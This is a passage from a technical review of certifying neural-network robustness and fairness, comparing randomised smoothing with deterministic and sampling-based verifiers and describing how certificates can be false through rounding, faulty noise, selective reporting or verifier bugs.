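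The rate of false approvals can be much higher for some groups of images than on average. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, false approvals made up 2.8% of all images but 6% of approved images, because ProxC approved fewer than half. The rate was 12% among approved cats and 3.8% among approved ships. Someone who relies on the 5% limit could therefore greatly underestimate the risk that an approval for a cat is false.

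### When several answers must all be right

Neither paper considers relational claims, but the union bound also applies to marginal guarantees. If each of k inputs comes from the same population as the calibration inputs, the chance that at least one certificate is false is at most k times the marginal error rate. For a string of 20 digits and an error rate of 5%, this bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The chance that all 20 certificates are right can't be calculated as 0.95²⁰, because difficult inputs may arrive together and every certificate depends on the same calibration.

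Lowering the marginal rate takes many more calibration runs. A marginal rate of γ requires at least 1/γ − 1 calibration inputs, whereas the number of runs CERTIFY needs rises only with the logarithm of 1/α. For 1,000 applicants and an overall failure probability of 0.001, RRISE would need a rate of one in a million for each applicant, and therefore at least 999,999 calibration inputs. At 10,000 runs each, calibration would take about 10 billion runs, compared with 100 million for certifying the 1,000 applicants directly.

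A marginal guarantee is better suited to collective certificates, because they can tolerate some errors. Among 1,000 predictions with a marginal error rate of 1%, at most 10 certificates are false on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance of 100 or more false certificates is at most 10%. Subtracting 99 from the number of certified predictions therefore gives a lower bound, with 90% confidence, on how many are correctly certified.

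Another approach is to calibrate on whole groups of inputs. Suppose the lender wants to compare each applicant with an imaginary twin from the other demographic group. The twins do not come from the population of applicants, so calibration on real applicants does not cover them. The lender could build such pairs, record the larger of the two overestimates for each pair, and choose δ from those. The proof for RRISE then covers both members of a future pair, provided their two Clopper–Pearson bounds share β. ProxC would also have to allow for the attacker changing both inputs. Two changes of length r amount to one joint change of length r√2, so ProxC's target at r = 0.14 would fall from 2.7% to 2.1%.

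Group calibration covers only pairs formed in the same way as the calibration pairs. It does not cover a pair that a lawyer picks out as the worst-treated, because that pair is not a random draw. Pointwise certificates do cover that pair if the lender has divided α among all the applicants.

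## How do deterministic and other sampling-based verifiers compare?

Unlike smoothing, deterministic verification can certify the original network, so each answer still takes a single model run. But the proof takes more computation as the network grows, and the relational verifiers below work on far smaller networks than smoothing does. To avoid this limit, engineers can train a network in a form that makes the proof easy, or test a random sample of inputs and accept a probabilistic guarantee about the original network.

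### Two copies and a confidence threshold

Athavale and colleagues prove global robustness and fairness with Marabou, a solver that searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints. They give it two copies of the network and have it search for two similar inputs that the network classifies differently, with the network's confidence on the first above κ. If Marabou shows that no such pair exists, the property holds for all pairs.

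Marabou only handles functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLUs, so it cannot handle softmax directly. Let zᵢ be the score of class i, let m be the highest score among the other n − 1 classes, and let S(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The softmax value for class i then lies between

S(zᵢ − m − ln(n − 1)) and S(zᵢ − m).

The upper bound comes from counting only the strongest rival, and the lower bound from treating all rivals as equally strong. (The paper prints a plus sign before the logarithm, but its error formula requires a minus.) Athavale and colleagues then approximate the curve S with 35 straight segments, allowing an error of at most 0.005.

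The gap between the two bounds is at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²,

which is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold κ, the verifier has to prove the property at κ minus this gap, and the proof only works for approximate confidences above one half. With ten classes, κ would have to be above 1, so the method could not certify anything about a network that reads digits. Athavale and colleagues say that it can handle two to five outputs.

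They tested it on four networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on data about loans, incomes, bar exams and reoffending. Larger networks were no more accurate on these data. For the loan network, they proved global robustness at confidences above 0.75 and found counterexamples below 0.7. The other three networks were robust at every confidence above 0.5, and each proof took 50 seconds or less.

Fairness proofs varied much more in time. Marabou took about 10 seconds to prove that gender never changes the loan network's decision at confidences above 0.5. For the reoffending network, it took 26 seconds to find unfair pairs differing in ethnicity at a threshold of 0.99, but 171 minutes to prove fairness at 0.999. The actual confidence on the counterexample was 0.969, so the network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999. Because this network has three classes, the gap in the softmax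 bounds leaves the thresholds in between undecided. A guarantee that starts at 0.999 may cover very few defendants.

### Bounding several executions together

Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, handles universal perturbations. Like many verifiers, it replaces each uncertain ReLU with straight lines above and below it. This gives a lower bound on each input's margin, the lead of the correct class over its rival. For input i and shared perturbation δ, the margin is at least aᵢ + Lᵢ·δ, where aᵢ is a number and Lᵢ contains one slope per input coordinate.

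The loan model shows why it helps to combine these bounds. If a shared error changes everyone's income by δ₁ and group field by δ₂, Ann's margin for approval is 2 + δ₁ + 4δ₂ and Ben's margin for refusal is 2 − δ₁ − 4δ₂. Either margin can become negative, but their average is always 2, so they cannot both be negative. Therefore no shared error changes both decisions.

RACoon generalises this to a weighted average, with weights λᵢ that are at least 0 and add up to 1. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, the average margin is at least

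Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ − ε Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢLᵢⱼ|.

When this bound is positive, no single perturbation can cause an error on every input in the group. Slopes in opposite directions cancel inside the absolute value, as they do for Ann and Ben. Without averaging, each of them has a bound of 2 − 5ε, which is negative when ε exceeds 0.4.

The line below an uncertain ReLU gives a valid bound at any slope from 0 to 1. Earlier verifiers chose these slopes separately for each input. RACoon adjusts them for all the inputs together, along with the weights, to maximise the average margin. In a demonstration on four networks, each with a pair of images, joint adjustment ruled out a shared attack every time, and separate adjustment never did.

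Twenty images can form over a million groups, so RACoon sets aside the images that an ordinary verifier can prove safe individually. From the rest, it takes up to about ten that came closest to being proved safe and analyses small groups of them. A final optimisation combines the bounds into a single bound on the total number of errors.

Banerjee and Singh compared RACoon with an earlier relational verifier that links the executions only at the input. RACoon raised the provable accuracy under a universal perturbation by up to 16.5 percentage points on sets of 20 handwritten digits from MNIST, and by up to 22 points on sets of 10 CIFAR-10 images. For strings of 20 binary digits, it lowered the bound on the number of misread digits by up to 8. RACoon took less than 8 seconds for 20 MNIST images, even on one of the larger networks. Banerjee and Singh say that it does not scale to networks trained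 on ImageNet and that it may fail to prove a true property.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound reduces these failures. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, the verifier splits an uncertain ReLU into two cases, "on" and "off". The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it proves every case, finds a real counterexample or runs out of time. RABBit (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) applies this approach to universal perturbations.

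SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, applies it to global robustness and splits on relational neurons, the differences between matching neurons in two copies of the network. Suppose the inputs to two matching ReLUs differ by between −1 and 1. If the difference is positive, the outputs differ by between zero and that amount, and the same holds in reverse if it is negative. A single pair of straight lines that covers both cases is loose in the middle, where it allows the outputs to differ by up to 0.5 even when the inputs are equal. Splitting at zero gives each case its own lines, which removes this error.

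In a small example, splitting on an ordinary ReLU bounded the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on a relational neuron narrowed the range to between −0.067 and 0.15. However, SABRE's bounds stay somewhat loose no matter how often it splits, because the difference between two inputs does not determine the difference between their outputs. SABRE can therefore fail to prove a true property even with unlimited time.

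Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. SABRE first runs RaVeN, an earlier verifier that does not split, and continues only if RaVeN fails. The benchmarks include ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Time limit (minutes) | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
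| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 | 42 | 67 | 47% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 | 31 | 54 | 54% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 | 23 | 27 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 30 to 120 | 10 | 23 | 21% |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 30 to 120 | 9 | 33 | 36% |

Overall, SABRE and RaVeN solved 319 problems, or 39%. The networks may still satisfy the property in many of the remaining problems, because a timeout is not evidence that the property holds or fails.

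On ACAS Xu, SABRE, which splits on relational neurons, solved 67 additional problems, compared with 12 and 9 for two methods that split on ordinary ReLUs. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary methods did better, solving 28 and 31 additional problems to SABRE's 23. Most of SABRE's deficit came from problems where the two images differed by at most one grey level. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the deficit to the large number of uncertain ReLUs in the CIFAR-10 network, which makes each split less useful.

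For images, the property is also less global than its name suggests, because it covers only pairs of inputs inside a small box around one chosen image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, each pixel could vary by 2 to 12 grey levels from that image, and the two inputs could differ by 1 to 3 levels per pixel. For ACAS Xu, the region comes from the operating ranges in the original benchmark, so those proofs cover a meaningful set of situations.

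### Which relational properties are harder?

Wurm shows that several other relational properties are as hard to decide as monotonicity, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. One is counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a protected attribute does not change the outcome. Another is non-interference, which requires that a private part of the input does not affect the output. Existing checkers for output limits or for the equivalence of two networks can decide these properties without modification, once the properties are translated into one of those problems.

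Detecting a backdoor is harder. A backdoor trigger is a fixed pattern that makes a network misbehave on whatever input it appears in, so checking a proposed trigger means showing that it works on every input. For most relational properties, a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network. For triggers built from a finite set of values, Wurm proves that detection is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problem classes. No polynomial number of robustness checks can therefore replace it unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists do not expect. A proposed universal perturbation over 20 listed images is easier to check because it takes only 20 model runs.

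A hardware fault or an imprecise chip may leave each weight uncertain within a small range. Verifying a property for all the weights in those ranges involves multiplying unknowns, because an uncertain weight in one layer multiplies values that depend on uncertain weights in earlier layers. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for ∃ℝ even for networks without ReLUs. ∃ℝ is a complexity class that includes NP and is probably larger, so proving something about every possible faulty copy is likely to be harder than comparing two known versions.

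These are worst-case results. They explain why no tool is fast on every network, but a particular network can still be easy to verify.

### Training a network that is easy to verify

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) leaves most of the network out of the proof. The main network, which can be any size, turns the input into a list of intermediate values. Two much simpler helper models calculate a lower and an upper limit for each value, and the model sets any value outside its limits to the nearest limit. A linear output layer then produces the answer.

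The verifier ignores the main network and checks the property for every set of intermediate values that the limits allow. If the property holds for all of them, it holds whatever the main network does. Training has three stages:

1. Train all the parts for accuracy, and keep the lower limits below the upper ones.
2. Continue training while a solver searches for pairs of inputs that violate the property. Each violation adds a penalty that grows until training removes it.
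3. Stop training for accuracy, and adjust the helper models and output layer until the solver proves that no violation remains.

Every model that Francobaldi and colleagues report reached zero violations. They tested monotonicity on nine artificial functions, including some that alternately rise and fall, and obtained a monotone approximation of each.

For robustness, they trained a network to recognise the digit zero and required its score to change by at most ε when no pixel changed by more than δ. An answer whose score is further than ε from the decision boundary then cannot flip under such a change, so one model run certifies it. They compared SMiLE with CROWN-IBP, a training method designed for robustness. Each table cell gives ordinary accuracy, followed by the percentage of test images that were both classified correctly and provably robust.

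| Largest pixel change δ | CROWN-IBP | SMiLE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 98.8 / 97.6 |
| 0.05 | 99.7 / 99.2 | 97.9 / 94.3 |
| 0.10 | 99.6 / 99.0 | 95.9 / 90.6 |

SMiLE was much faster in use, classifying and certifying 1,000 images in 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP. An ordinary network took 0.02 seconds to classify them without certification. But SMiLE's 90.6% at δ = 0.10 is a weak result. Only about a tenth of the digits are zeros, so a model that always answered "not zero" would be perfectly robust and right about 90% of the time.

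The design also limits how much the main network can contribute. The property has to hold for any two inputs that are close enough, including two identical ones, for which the verifier still allows the intermediate values to take any two settings within the limits. Once the helper models have set those limits, the main network can therefore change the final score by at most ε. In the robustness tests, ε was between 0.75 and 1.25 and the helper models were linear, which helps to explain the lower accuracy. For monotonicity, the permitted variation is zero, so the helper models and the output layer effectively determine the answer.

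To test fairness, Francobaldi and colleagues used three datasets, covering reoffending, law school and crime rates, and limited how much the model's score could change when a person's recorded race changed. SMiLE was more accurate than CertiFair, Khedr and Shoukry's method, at a similar or better level of fairness on the test data. SMiLE also guaranteed the limit for people outside the test data. However, the limit applies to scores, so two people who differ only in recorded race can still get different decisions if their scores fall on either side of the decision boundary.

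### Certifying with one run

Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how fast the scores can change anywhere in the input space. A linear layer's stretch factor is the most it can multiply the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, and a ReLU never increases that distance. In a network of stacked layers, the product of the stretch factors is therefore a Lipschitz constant K for the whole network.

This gives a certificate from one run. Suppose the top score leads every other score by at least M. A perturbation of length r changes the difference between two scores by at most √2·K·r, so the class stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

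M/(√2·K).

With K = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. The factor √2 allows for the two scores moving in opposite directions. If one of the scores is fixed, as in the loan model, the factor disappears. The loan model's score has a stretch factor of √17 = 4.12, so Ann's lead of 2 gives a radius of 0.49, the same as smoothing gives her. This certificate applies to the model that made the decision, and computing it takes one run instead of 100,000.

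The bound holds between any two inputs, so it also gives global robustness. As Athavale and colleagues describe, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds a "no answer" class for inputs where the top class's lead is too small. Any input that gets a real answer has a guaranteed radius around it. The same bound limits the difference between two people's scores, which is a form of individual fairness if the ℓ2 distance suits the task.

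It is hard to keep K small while the network remains accurate. Ten layers that each double distances give K = 1,024, which makes the certified radius useless even if the network never stretches an input that much. Engineers therefore have to restrict the layers during training, which rules out some functions that an ordinary network could learn. Network size affects the proof much less than it does with Marabou or SABRE, because there are no on-off patterns to consider.

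Smoothing needs no such restrictions on the layers, because its Lipschitz bound comes from the noise.

### Sampling inputs instead of noise

Sampling can also give a guarantee about the original network. Blohm and colleagues (2025) offer one called probably approximately global robustness. It allows a small share of inputs to be non-robust, and it has a small probability of being false. The number of inputs to test does not depend on the input dimension.

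In the simplest version, a lender draws 688 applicants at random and proves that the model is locally robust around each. If at least 1% of applicants were non-robust, the chance that the sample would miss all of them is at most 0.99⁶⁸⁸, which is less than 0.001. The lender can therefore conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that the model is robust around at least 99% of applicants. The calculation uses only probabilities, so it is the same whether an input has eight fields or 150,528 colour values.

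Some applicants will be close to the boundary and fail the check. The lender can then add a confidence threshold, and can use an ε-net to avoid choosing it in advance. For a given family of sets, an ε-net is a sample that includes at least one member of every set whose probability is at least ε. Here ε is a probability, not a distance, and each set contains the non-robust inputs with confidence above some threshold κ. Raising κ only removes inputs, so the sets are nested, and a sample that includes a member of the smallest set whose probability is at least 1% also includes a member of every larger set. This is why 688 inputs are still enough. If the most confident non-robust applicant in the sample has a confidence of 0.8, the lender can conclude that at most 1% of all applicants are both non-robust and above 0.8.

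If the lender also wants to choose the radius afterwards, the sets are no longer nested and the sample must be larger. A standard bound for ε-nets gives about 16,600 inputs for the same 1% and 99.9%, and this number still doesn't depend on the input dimension.

This guarantee covers every perturbation around an input, but it only covers inputs on average, so it resembles the marginal guarantee of ProxC. It also depends on how the lender checks each sampled input, because a deterministic verifier can prove that the input is robust, while a failed attack cannot. The lender can count an undecided input as non-robust, which keeps the guarantee valid but may make it too weak to be useful.

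PT-LiRPA uses sampling inside a verifier. LiRPA (linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis) methods put straight-line bounds on each ReLU, as RACoon does. To draw those lines, a verifier needs a range for the value entering each ReLU, and the ranges it calculates get looser with each layer. PT-LiRPA instead estimates the ranges by running the network on random inputs from the region. The estimated ranges are narrower, so the bounds on the output are tighter, but the proof is then probabilistic because the sample may have missed the extreme values.

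The values that sampling misses can matter a lot when there are many inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up the changes to 784 pixels, and each pixel can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, so the largest possible total is 78.4. In 4,603 random samples, the largest total would typically be about 6, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel out. Those samples show with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of random perturbations exceed the observed maximum, but an attacker can choose the perturbation that reaches 78.4. How useful a sampled range is against an attacker therefore depends on how much the method allows for unseen extremes.

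### The methods side by side

In the table, "worst case" means the guarantee covers every perturbation or pair of inputs within its stated region. The number of runs is per answer and excludes any initial verification or training.

| Method | What it certifies | Worst case or average | Sampling error | Scale | Model runs per answer | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-composition with Marabou | original network | worst case | none | up to 50 neurons and 2 to 5 classes | 1 | global robustness, fairness |
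| RACoon, RABBit | original network | worst case, for listed inputs | none | RACoon: MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks | 1 | universal perturbations; misread digits in a string (RACoon) |
| SABRE | original network | worst case, within a chosen region | none | 305 to 9,518 neurons | 1 | global robustness |
| SMiLE | specially trained network | worst case | none | depends on the helper models; tested on MNIST and tables of data | 1 | monotonicity, robustness, fairness |
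| Lipschitz-bounded network | specially trained network | worst case | none | limited by training more than by proof | 1 | robustness, limits on score differences |
| Probably approximately global robustness | original network | average over inputs, worst case around each | yes | limited by the local check | 1 | global robustness |
| PT-LiRPA | original network | one region, with a probabilistic bound | yes | limited by the underlying verifier | 1 | local robustness |
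| Randomised smoothing | smoothed classifier | worst case | yes | ImageNet | 100 or more; often 100,000 for a radius | robustness, fairness, collective certificates, agreement between versions |

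## In what ways can a smoothing certificate be false?

Besides the theorem, a certificate depends on a random sample, the computer's arithmetic and the source of its random numbers. The failure probability α covers only the chance of an unlucky sample. Faults in the arithmetic or the noise can make CERTIFY return the same false radius on every run, however small α is. Even a true certificate applies to the exact vote, while users receive a prediction based on a sample of votes.

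### A million certificates

If a service runs CERTIFY on a million inputs at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 1,000. To be 99.9% confident that none is false, the service would need an α of one in a billion, which takes about three times as many runs of the network for the same radius.

The actual number of false certificates is usually far below 1,000. If the service always certifies the largest radius it can, about 1,000 of the lower bounds on the class probability will be too high, but only slightly. With 100,000 runs and a true class probability of 0.84, a bound that fails overstates the radius by about 0.001σ on average. The certificate is then false only if the smoothed classifier changes its answer within that extra distance, which would require the base network to behave almost exactly like the worst-case half-space.

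If the service checks only one fixed radius, only inputs that narrowly miss it are at risk of a false certificate. A radius of σ requires a class probability above 0.841. An input with a true probability of 0.84 has about a one in 100,000 chance of being certified, and at 0.83 the chance is negligible.

### Picking out the lucky results

These estimates assume that nobody selects among the results. Suppose a vendor has an input that falls just short of the required radius, and each run of CERTIFY has a 0.001 chance of passing it. After 5,000 runs, the chance of at least one pass is 99.3%. If the vendor shows a customer only a passing run, the customer sees a certificate at α = 0.001 that is certainly false.

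Large samples limit what the vendor can gain from repeated attempts. If the true class probability is 0.84, the best of a million attempts would overstate the radius by about 0.01σ with 100,000 votes per attempt, and by about 0.25σ with 100.

The customer can correct for the selection by running CERTIFY once with fresh noise, after the vendor has committed to a network and an input. A false certificate then has at most a 0.001 chance (α) of being issued again. If the vendor may submit many inputs, the customer should divide α by the number of submissions.

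Searching over noisy votes can also make a true certificate look false. Jin and colleagues (2022) reported attacks that found counterexamples inside certified radii. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce the result and suspected that the sampling was at fault. The attack refined its perturbation over many sampled votes and apparently accepted a bare majority for the wrong class. With enough attempts, such a search will find a majority that arose by chance. To refute a certificate, an attacker has to draw a fresh sample at the final altered input and show that the wrong class leads by more than chance can explain.

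### How rounding can reveal the original input

Voráček and Hein found certificates that are false because of rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it rounds the result of almost every addition, including the addition of noise to a pixel. This makes some results impossible for some starting values. In their toy number format, adding noise to 6.5 can give 2 or 2.25, but never 2.125, although the format can store 2.125. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have much smaller gaps, but the last digits of a noisy pixel can still rule out a particular original value.

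Floating-point rounding breaks the argument behind the theorem, which relies on the distributions of noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlapping heavily. Voráček and Hein consider a CIFAR-10 image in which at least half of the 3,072 colour values are above 4/255, with σ = 1. They calculate that, for some other image differing by at most 2/255 in any value, the chance that a noisy copy of the first could also be a noisy copy of the second is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. In exact arithmetic, the two distributions would overlap by at least 83%. A base network that reacts to the last digits of the values can therefore give every noisy copy of one image the same class and treat the neighbouring image quite differently.

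The simplest example has a single number as its input and σ = 0.5. At 210/255, or 0.82, all 100,000 votes went to class 1, and a deliberately cautious formula certified a radius of 1.26. The Clopper–Pearson bound would have given 1.9. The input 0 is within both radii, but class 1 got only 46% of the votes there, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0. More runs would not help, because the votes at 210/255 would still be unanimous.

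Voráček and Hein also built a two-class classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary smoothing certified every image at a radius of 3, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could add such a component to a normal network to pass an official robustness test on images the company already knew.

The problem seems much smaller for networks not designed to exploit it. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the certified accuracies from ordinary and sound certificates differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at every noise level and radius in the main comparison. Voráček and Hein caution that failing to find a counterexample does not prove the ordinary certificates correct.

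### Adding noise without the rounding error

Their repair works for inputs that take a limited set of values, such as the 256 levels of a colour. It rounds each noisy colour value to a whole level before the base network runs, which removes the information in the last digits. The theorem still applies because the rounding step counts as part of the base network.

The procedure samples each rounded noisy value directly instead of adding Gaussian noise. Each value has only a few thousand possible outcomes, and software can calculate their probabilities as precisely as necessary. The procedure then picks an outcome with a random whole number made from 64 fair coin flips. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture, the chance that the finite number of flips affects even one value is below 4 in a million. In the one-number example, the procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which no longer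 reaches the other class.

Making this noise is slower, but the same noise can serve for every image. The table gives the time per image.

| Dataset and model runs | Ordinary smoothing | Sound, shared noise | Sound, fresh noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Calculating the probabilities takes another four to six minutes, once for each noise level.

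Sharing the noise across images leaves each certificate's failure probability unchanged, but the failures are no longer independent. Among a million certificates at α = 0.001 with fresh noise, the number of false ones is very unlikely to exceed about 1,100. With shared noise, the expected number is still at most 1,000, but one unlucky set of noise samples could produce many more. Markov's inequality guarantees only that the chance of 100,000 or more is at most 1%. Shared noise must also stay secret until the inputs are fixed, because an attacker who knew it could search for an input for which that noise gives a false certificate. Shared noise is therefore better suited to a test set than to a public service.

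For inputs that are not already on a grid, such as sensor readings, Voráček and Hein suggest rounding the input first and subtracting the distance it moved from the certified radius. For 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 0.001, this costs at most 0.028. (The paper prints 0.055, which is twice the correct figure.)

### Faulty or manipulated noise

The certificate assumes that the noise samples are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called a seed, then transform them into Gaussian noise. CERTIFY cannot detect whether the result meets this assumption.

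An ordinary software bug could make a certificate false. Suppose a bug halves the noise, while the formula still uses the intended σ. Ann's loan application is 0.49 from the decision boundary. With the weaker noise, more of the votes agree, and the certified radius approaches 0.97 as the number of runs grows. Or suppose a program resets its seed after every 1,000 copies, so that 100,000 unanimous votes are the same 1,000 votes counted a hundred times. CERTIFY would then report a radius of 3.81σ, although the evidence supports only 2.46σ. The base network can also make the votes dependent. Voráček and Hein give the example of a network that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards.

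Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, deliberately made slight alterations to a random number generator that changed the shape of the noise, and made the certified radius up to 81 times too large. This extreme is possible only if the correct radius was below 0.05σ, because no radius can exceed 3.81σ with 100,000 runs. The least effective of their covert changes made a substantial difference for only 4% of images.

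The manipulation was hard to detect. With its default settings, the suite of tests for random number generators published by NIST, the US standards body, missed the subtler changes. The most sensitive tests caught them only with samples of more than 100,000 bits, while NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits. The suite also checks the raw numbers, not the Gaussian noise made from them. When Dahiya and colleagues tested the noise itself, no single test reliably caught every change.

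They recommend testing the noise with several methods on about 100,000 values, and treating both the generator and the reshaping step as security-critical. They acknowledge that assuming the attacker has access to the generator is a strong assumption, but point out that the US National Security Agency put a back door into a standard generator used for encryption. Continuous testing is impractical because the NIST suite takes hours to run. A customer who doubts a vendor's noise can instead repeat the certification with an independent generator on another machine. This would expose manipulated noise, but not a network built to exploit rounding.

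### The certified vote and the served answer

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, stress that nobody can run the smoothed classifier g itself. The deployed system takes a vote over a finite number of noisy copies of the input, and near the boundary of g the result can vary between calls.

For example, suppose "cat" has a class probability of 0.99 at some image, σ = 0.5, and CERTIFY has correctly certified a radius of 1.14. An attacker changes the image by a distance of 1.1, which in the worst case lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.55. "Cat" is still the majority class, so g returns it and the certificate is true. But if the deployed system takes a simple majority vote over 101 noisy copies, it returns "cat" only 85% of the time. Two users who submit the same altered image would get different answers about 26% of the time.

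PREDICT replaces most of these wrong answers with abstentions. If two classes share all the votes, then with 100 copies and α = 0.001 it returns a class only if that class gets at least about two-thirds of them. On the altered image, it would abstain 99% of the time and return the wrong class less than once in 100,000 calls. With 10,000 copies, it would almost always return "cat".

The smaller certified radius that Cohen and colleagues suggest would prevent most abstentions. PREDICT with 1,000 copies has a 99.9% chance of returning the majority class if that class has a probability of at least 0.60. Keeping the probability above 0.60 instead of 0.50 reduces the radius by 0.25σ, from 1.14 to 1.01 in this example.

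On unaltered inputs, PREDICT rarely disagrees with a much larger vote. When Cohen and colleagues compared it with a vote over 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, it returned a different class for 0% of images, after rounding, even when it used only 100 copies.

The same gap affects relational claims. If a certificate shows that g gives two similar applicants the same answer, the served answers can contradict each other only if at least one differs from g's answer. With PREDICT at α = 0.001, the chance of that is at most 0.002 per pair. With a simple majority vote, it can approach one half when one of the applicants is close to the decision boundary.

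Random answers near the boundary also hinder attackers. Maho and colleagues tried three attacks on 200 ImageNet images, using only the system's labels. The attacks needed perturbations at least 30 times the certified radii. They were less effective when the system took votes over fewer noisy copies of an image, because the boundary is harder to find when the answers near it keep changing. This is evidence only about attackers who see just the labels, since an attacker with a copy of the network could average over as many noisy copies of an image as necessary.

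### Do deterministic verifiers avoid these faults?

A deterministic verifier has no sampling error, but it too is subject to rounding error. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes a search for inputs that violate properties a verifier has supposedly proved. Voráček and Hein think this can be fixed, because a verifier can widen its bounds to allow for its own rounding.

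*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) identifies a problem that remains after that repair. A verifier proves a property of the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed network is a program whose results depend on the order of its additions. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

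Szász and colleagues built networks that read handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy in some settings and 0.11% in others, and used them to test eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed at least two of the four kinds of planted fault. They do not offer a verifier that would catch all four, but they expect that one would have to assume a fixed order of operations and follow it exactly. Another possibility is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error.

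Smoothing has an advantage here because CERTIFY runs the actual program. The smoothing theorem allows any base network, even a random one, so rounding inside the network does not invalidate the certificate, but rounding when noise is added to the input does. This advantage depends on certifying and serving the network under the same conditions. If an engineer certifies it on one type of chip in large batches and serves it on another type in small batches, the base network may no longer be the same function.

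Verifiers are also complicated programs, and some contain bugs. At a 2023 competition, the solver Marabou reported proofs for every problem in one set, but its result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it used. Athavale and colleagues' proofs of global robustness also rely on Marabou, although nothing suggests that this fault affected them.

Such errors are hard to notice when no other tool can prove the property or find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 26 networks trained to have 206 hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. A verifier that reports robustness on one of those problems must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including Marabou. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the competition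 now includes problems of this kind.

Some verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check, so users need to trust only the checker. Zhou and colleagues note that this feature is tied to a particular verifier and can't be used to test most others. CERTIFY is much shorter than a verifier, which leaves less room for bugs, but its output contains no proof, so someone who doubts a smoothing certificate has to repeat the model runs.

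## What can a safety claim rest on?

A certificate without these faults supplies only one statement in the argument that a system is safe. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power call that larger argument a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use nearly the same definition. Anthropic, which published sketches of such arguments in 2024, considers it probably infeasible to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. It suggests that a safety case should ideally lead to a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

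### The sentence a certificate adds

For the image that got 99,000 of 100,000 votes for "cat", the certificate adds this to a safety case:

> The smoothed classifier g, built from base network f with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, returns "cat" for every input within an ℓ2 distance of 1.14 of image x. The certification procedure had at most a 0.001 chance of producing a false certificate for x.

For a relational property, such as individual fairness among 1,000 loan applicants, the sentence is longer:

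> For every pair x, x′ among these 1,000 applicants, the approval probabilities estimated from 215,000 runs per applicant differ by at most d(x, x′) + 0.01. Before sampling, the chance that any pair would exceed this limit was below 0.001.

The lender can also use Yeom and Fredrikson's theorem to state, with no failure probability, that the exact approval probabilities of any two people x and x′ differ by at most d(x, x′).

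None of these sentences is about correctness or safety. Anyone who uses the first in a safety case to argue that nobody can trick a system into mislabelling the picture must also show that "cat" is the right label, that real alterations are shorter than 1.14, and that the system in use returns g's answer.

### A certified answer can be wrong

Researchers often describe the certified radius as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input altered to cause a mistake. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that the radius only bounds the distance to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to a different class. The two descriptions agree if the original input is unaltered and correctly classified. Experimenters know whether a test image meets these conditions, but the operators of a deployed system don't know whether an incoming input meets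 either of them.

Suppose Dan, like Ben, belongs to group 0 and earns 48, so the loan model refuses him with a certified radius of 0.49. He then claims to earn 53, and the model approves him with a certified radius of 0.73. The certificate for the false application is correct, and its radius is larger than the one for the honest application. Cullen and colleagues note that adversarial examples may tend to have small radii because they usually lie close to a decision boundary, but they stress that no theorem supports this.

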